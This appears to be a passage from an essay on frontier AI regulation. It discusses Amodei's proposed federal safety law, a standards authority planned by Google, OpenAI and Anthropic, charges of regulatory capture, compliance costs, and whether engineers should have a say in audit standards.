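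Amodei wanted a government agency with legal power to block unsafe models, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. In November 2026 he outlined a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them as compulsory risk assessments, independent tests backed by a government power to block models, evaluators working inside companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Individual experts from independent organisations would work as evaluators under this plan, but engineers as a profession would have no vote on the rules.

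OpenAI published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal specified some parts, above all the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. Engineers' knowledge matters most in those unfinished parts, and a professional body with good ideas about measurement could still influence them.

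OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported soon afterwards that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's tentative name and adds that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

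*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the most detailed account of the safety authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It says the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify individual auditors and auditing firms. The companies had not decided who could join. Their working group was considering Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

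If only developers can join, the authority will be a trade association that regulates its own members. Individual engineers would be involved mainly through the certification of auditors. That could matter a great deal, because the authority could end up writing the audit standards that the Illinois law relies on. The companies under audit would then help decide who is qualified to audit them. A professional body of evaluators would have a much stronger claim to a say in that decision if it first wrote a respected standard than if it asked for a board seat.

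### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have accused the companies of seeking rules that protect them from competition, as Stigler's theory would predict. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that favours Sacks, quotes him calling the plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. He said in August that the body would not really regulate itself, because it would report to the government, and that it would lead to "pure regulatory capture".

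The first half of that objection no longer fits the companies' plan, which had lost its government oversight by late September, but the second half now fits it better. A public agency has at least some reason to resist the companies it regulates, whereas an authority that those companies set up, fund and staff has to establish its own independence from them.

Amodei asked for a limited antitrust waiver so that laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. They have a legitimate reason to want one, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law even if their motives are good. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that doing both could look like "moat digging".

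The cost of compliance is the easiest part of the accusation to check. As an illustration, suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, and 4% for one with $500 million a year. The American state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from their main duties. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models are below the frontier, but he defines the frontier by benchmark scores, so a small company with an exceptionally capable model would have to pay. A waiting period has a similar effect, because the leading company stays ahead if every developer must wait 30 days to release a new model.

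However, these proposals would also bind the companies that make them, and the opponents have interests too. 李 reports that public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia helped to stall the White House's draft order. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, and Meta competes with the three laboratories, so neither is a neutral judge of whether testing is necessary. In Congress, some critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams.

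In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was winning that race. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The November outline is less open to this criticism than companies acting on their own authority, because it would let the government block a model. Even so, Anthropic says it has already taken first steps towards following the outline voluntarily, so a law based on it would cost Anthropic less than it would cost most rivals. Brookings called an earlier version of the companies' offer "obviously self-serving" but a possible way for democratic governments to gain some control.

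Including engineers' representatives would not automatically protect a standards body from capture, because an elected representative could be a Google engineer voting on a test that Google's next model might fail. The experience of Britain's doctors is a warning about electing representatives from within a profession. A seat for engineers would be more useful if its holder had left the laboratories, could not return for a fixed period, and were paid from a compulsory fee that the companies could not withhold. A professional body could nominate such a person, but none of the published proposals provides for it.
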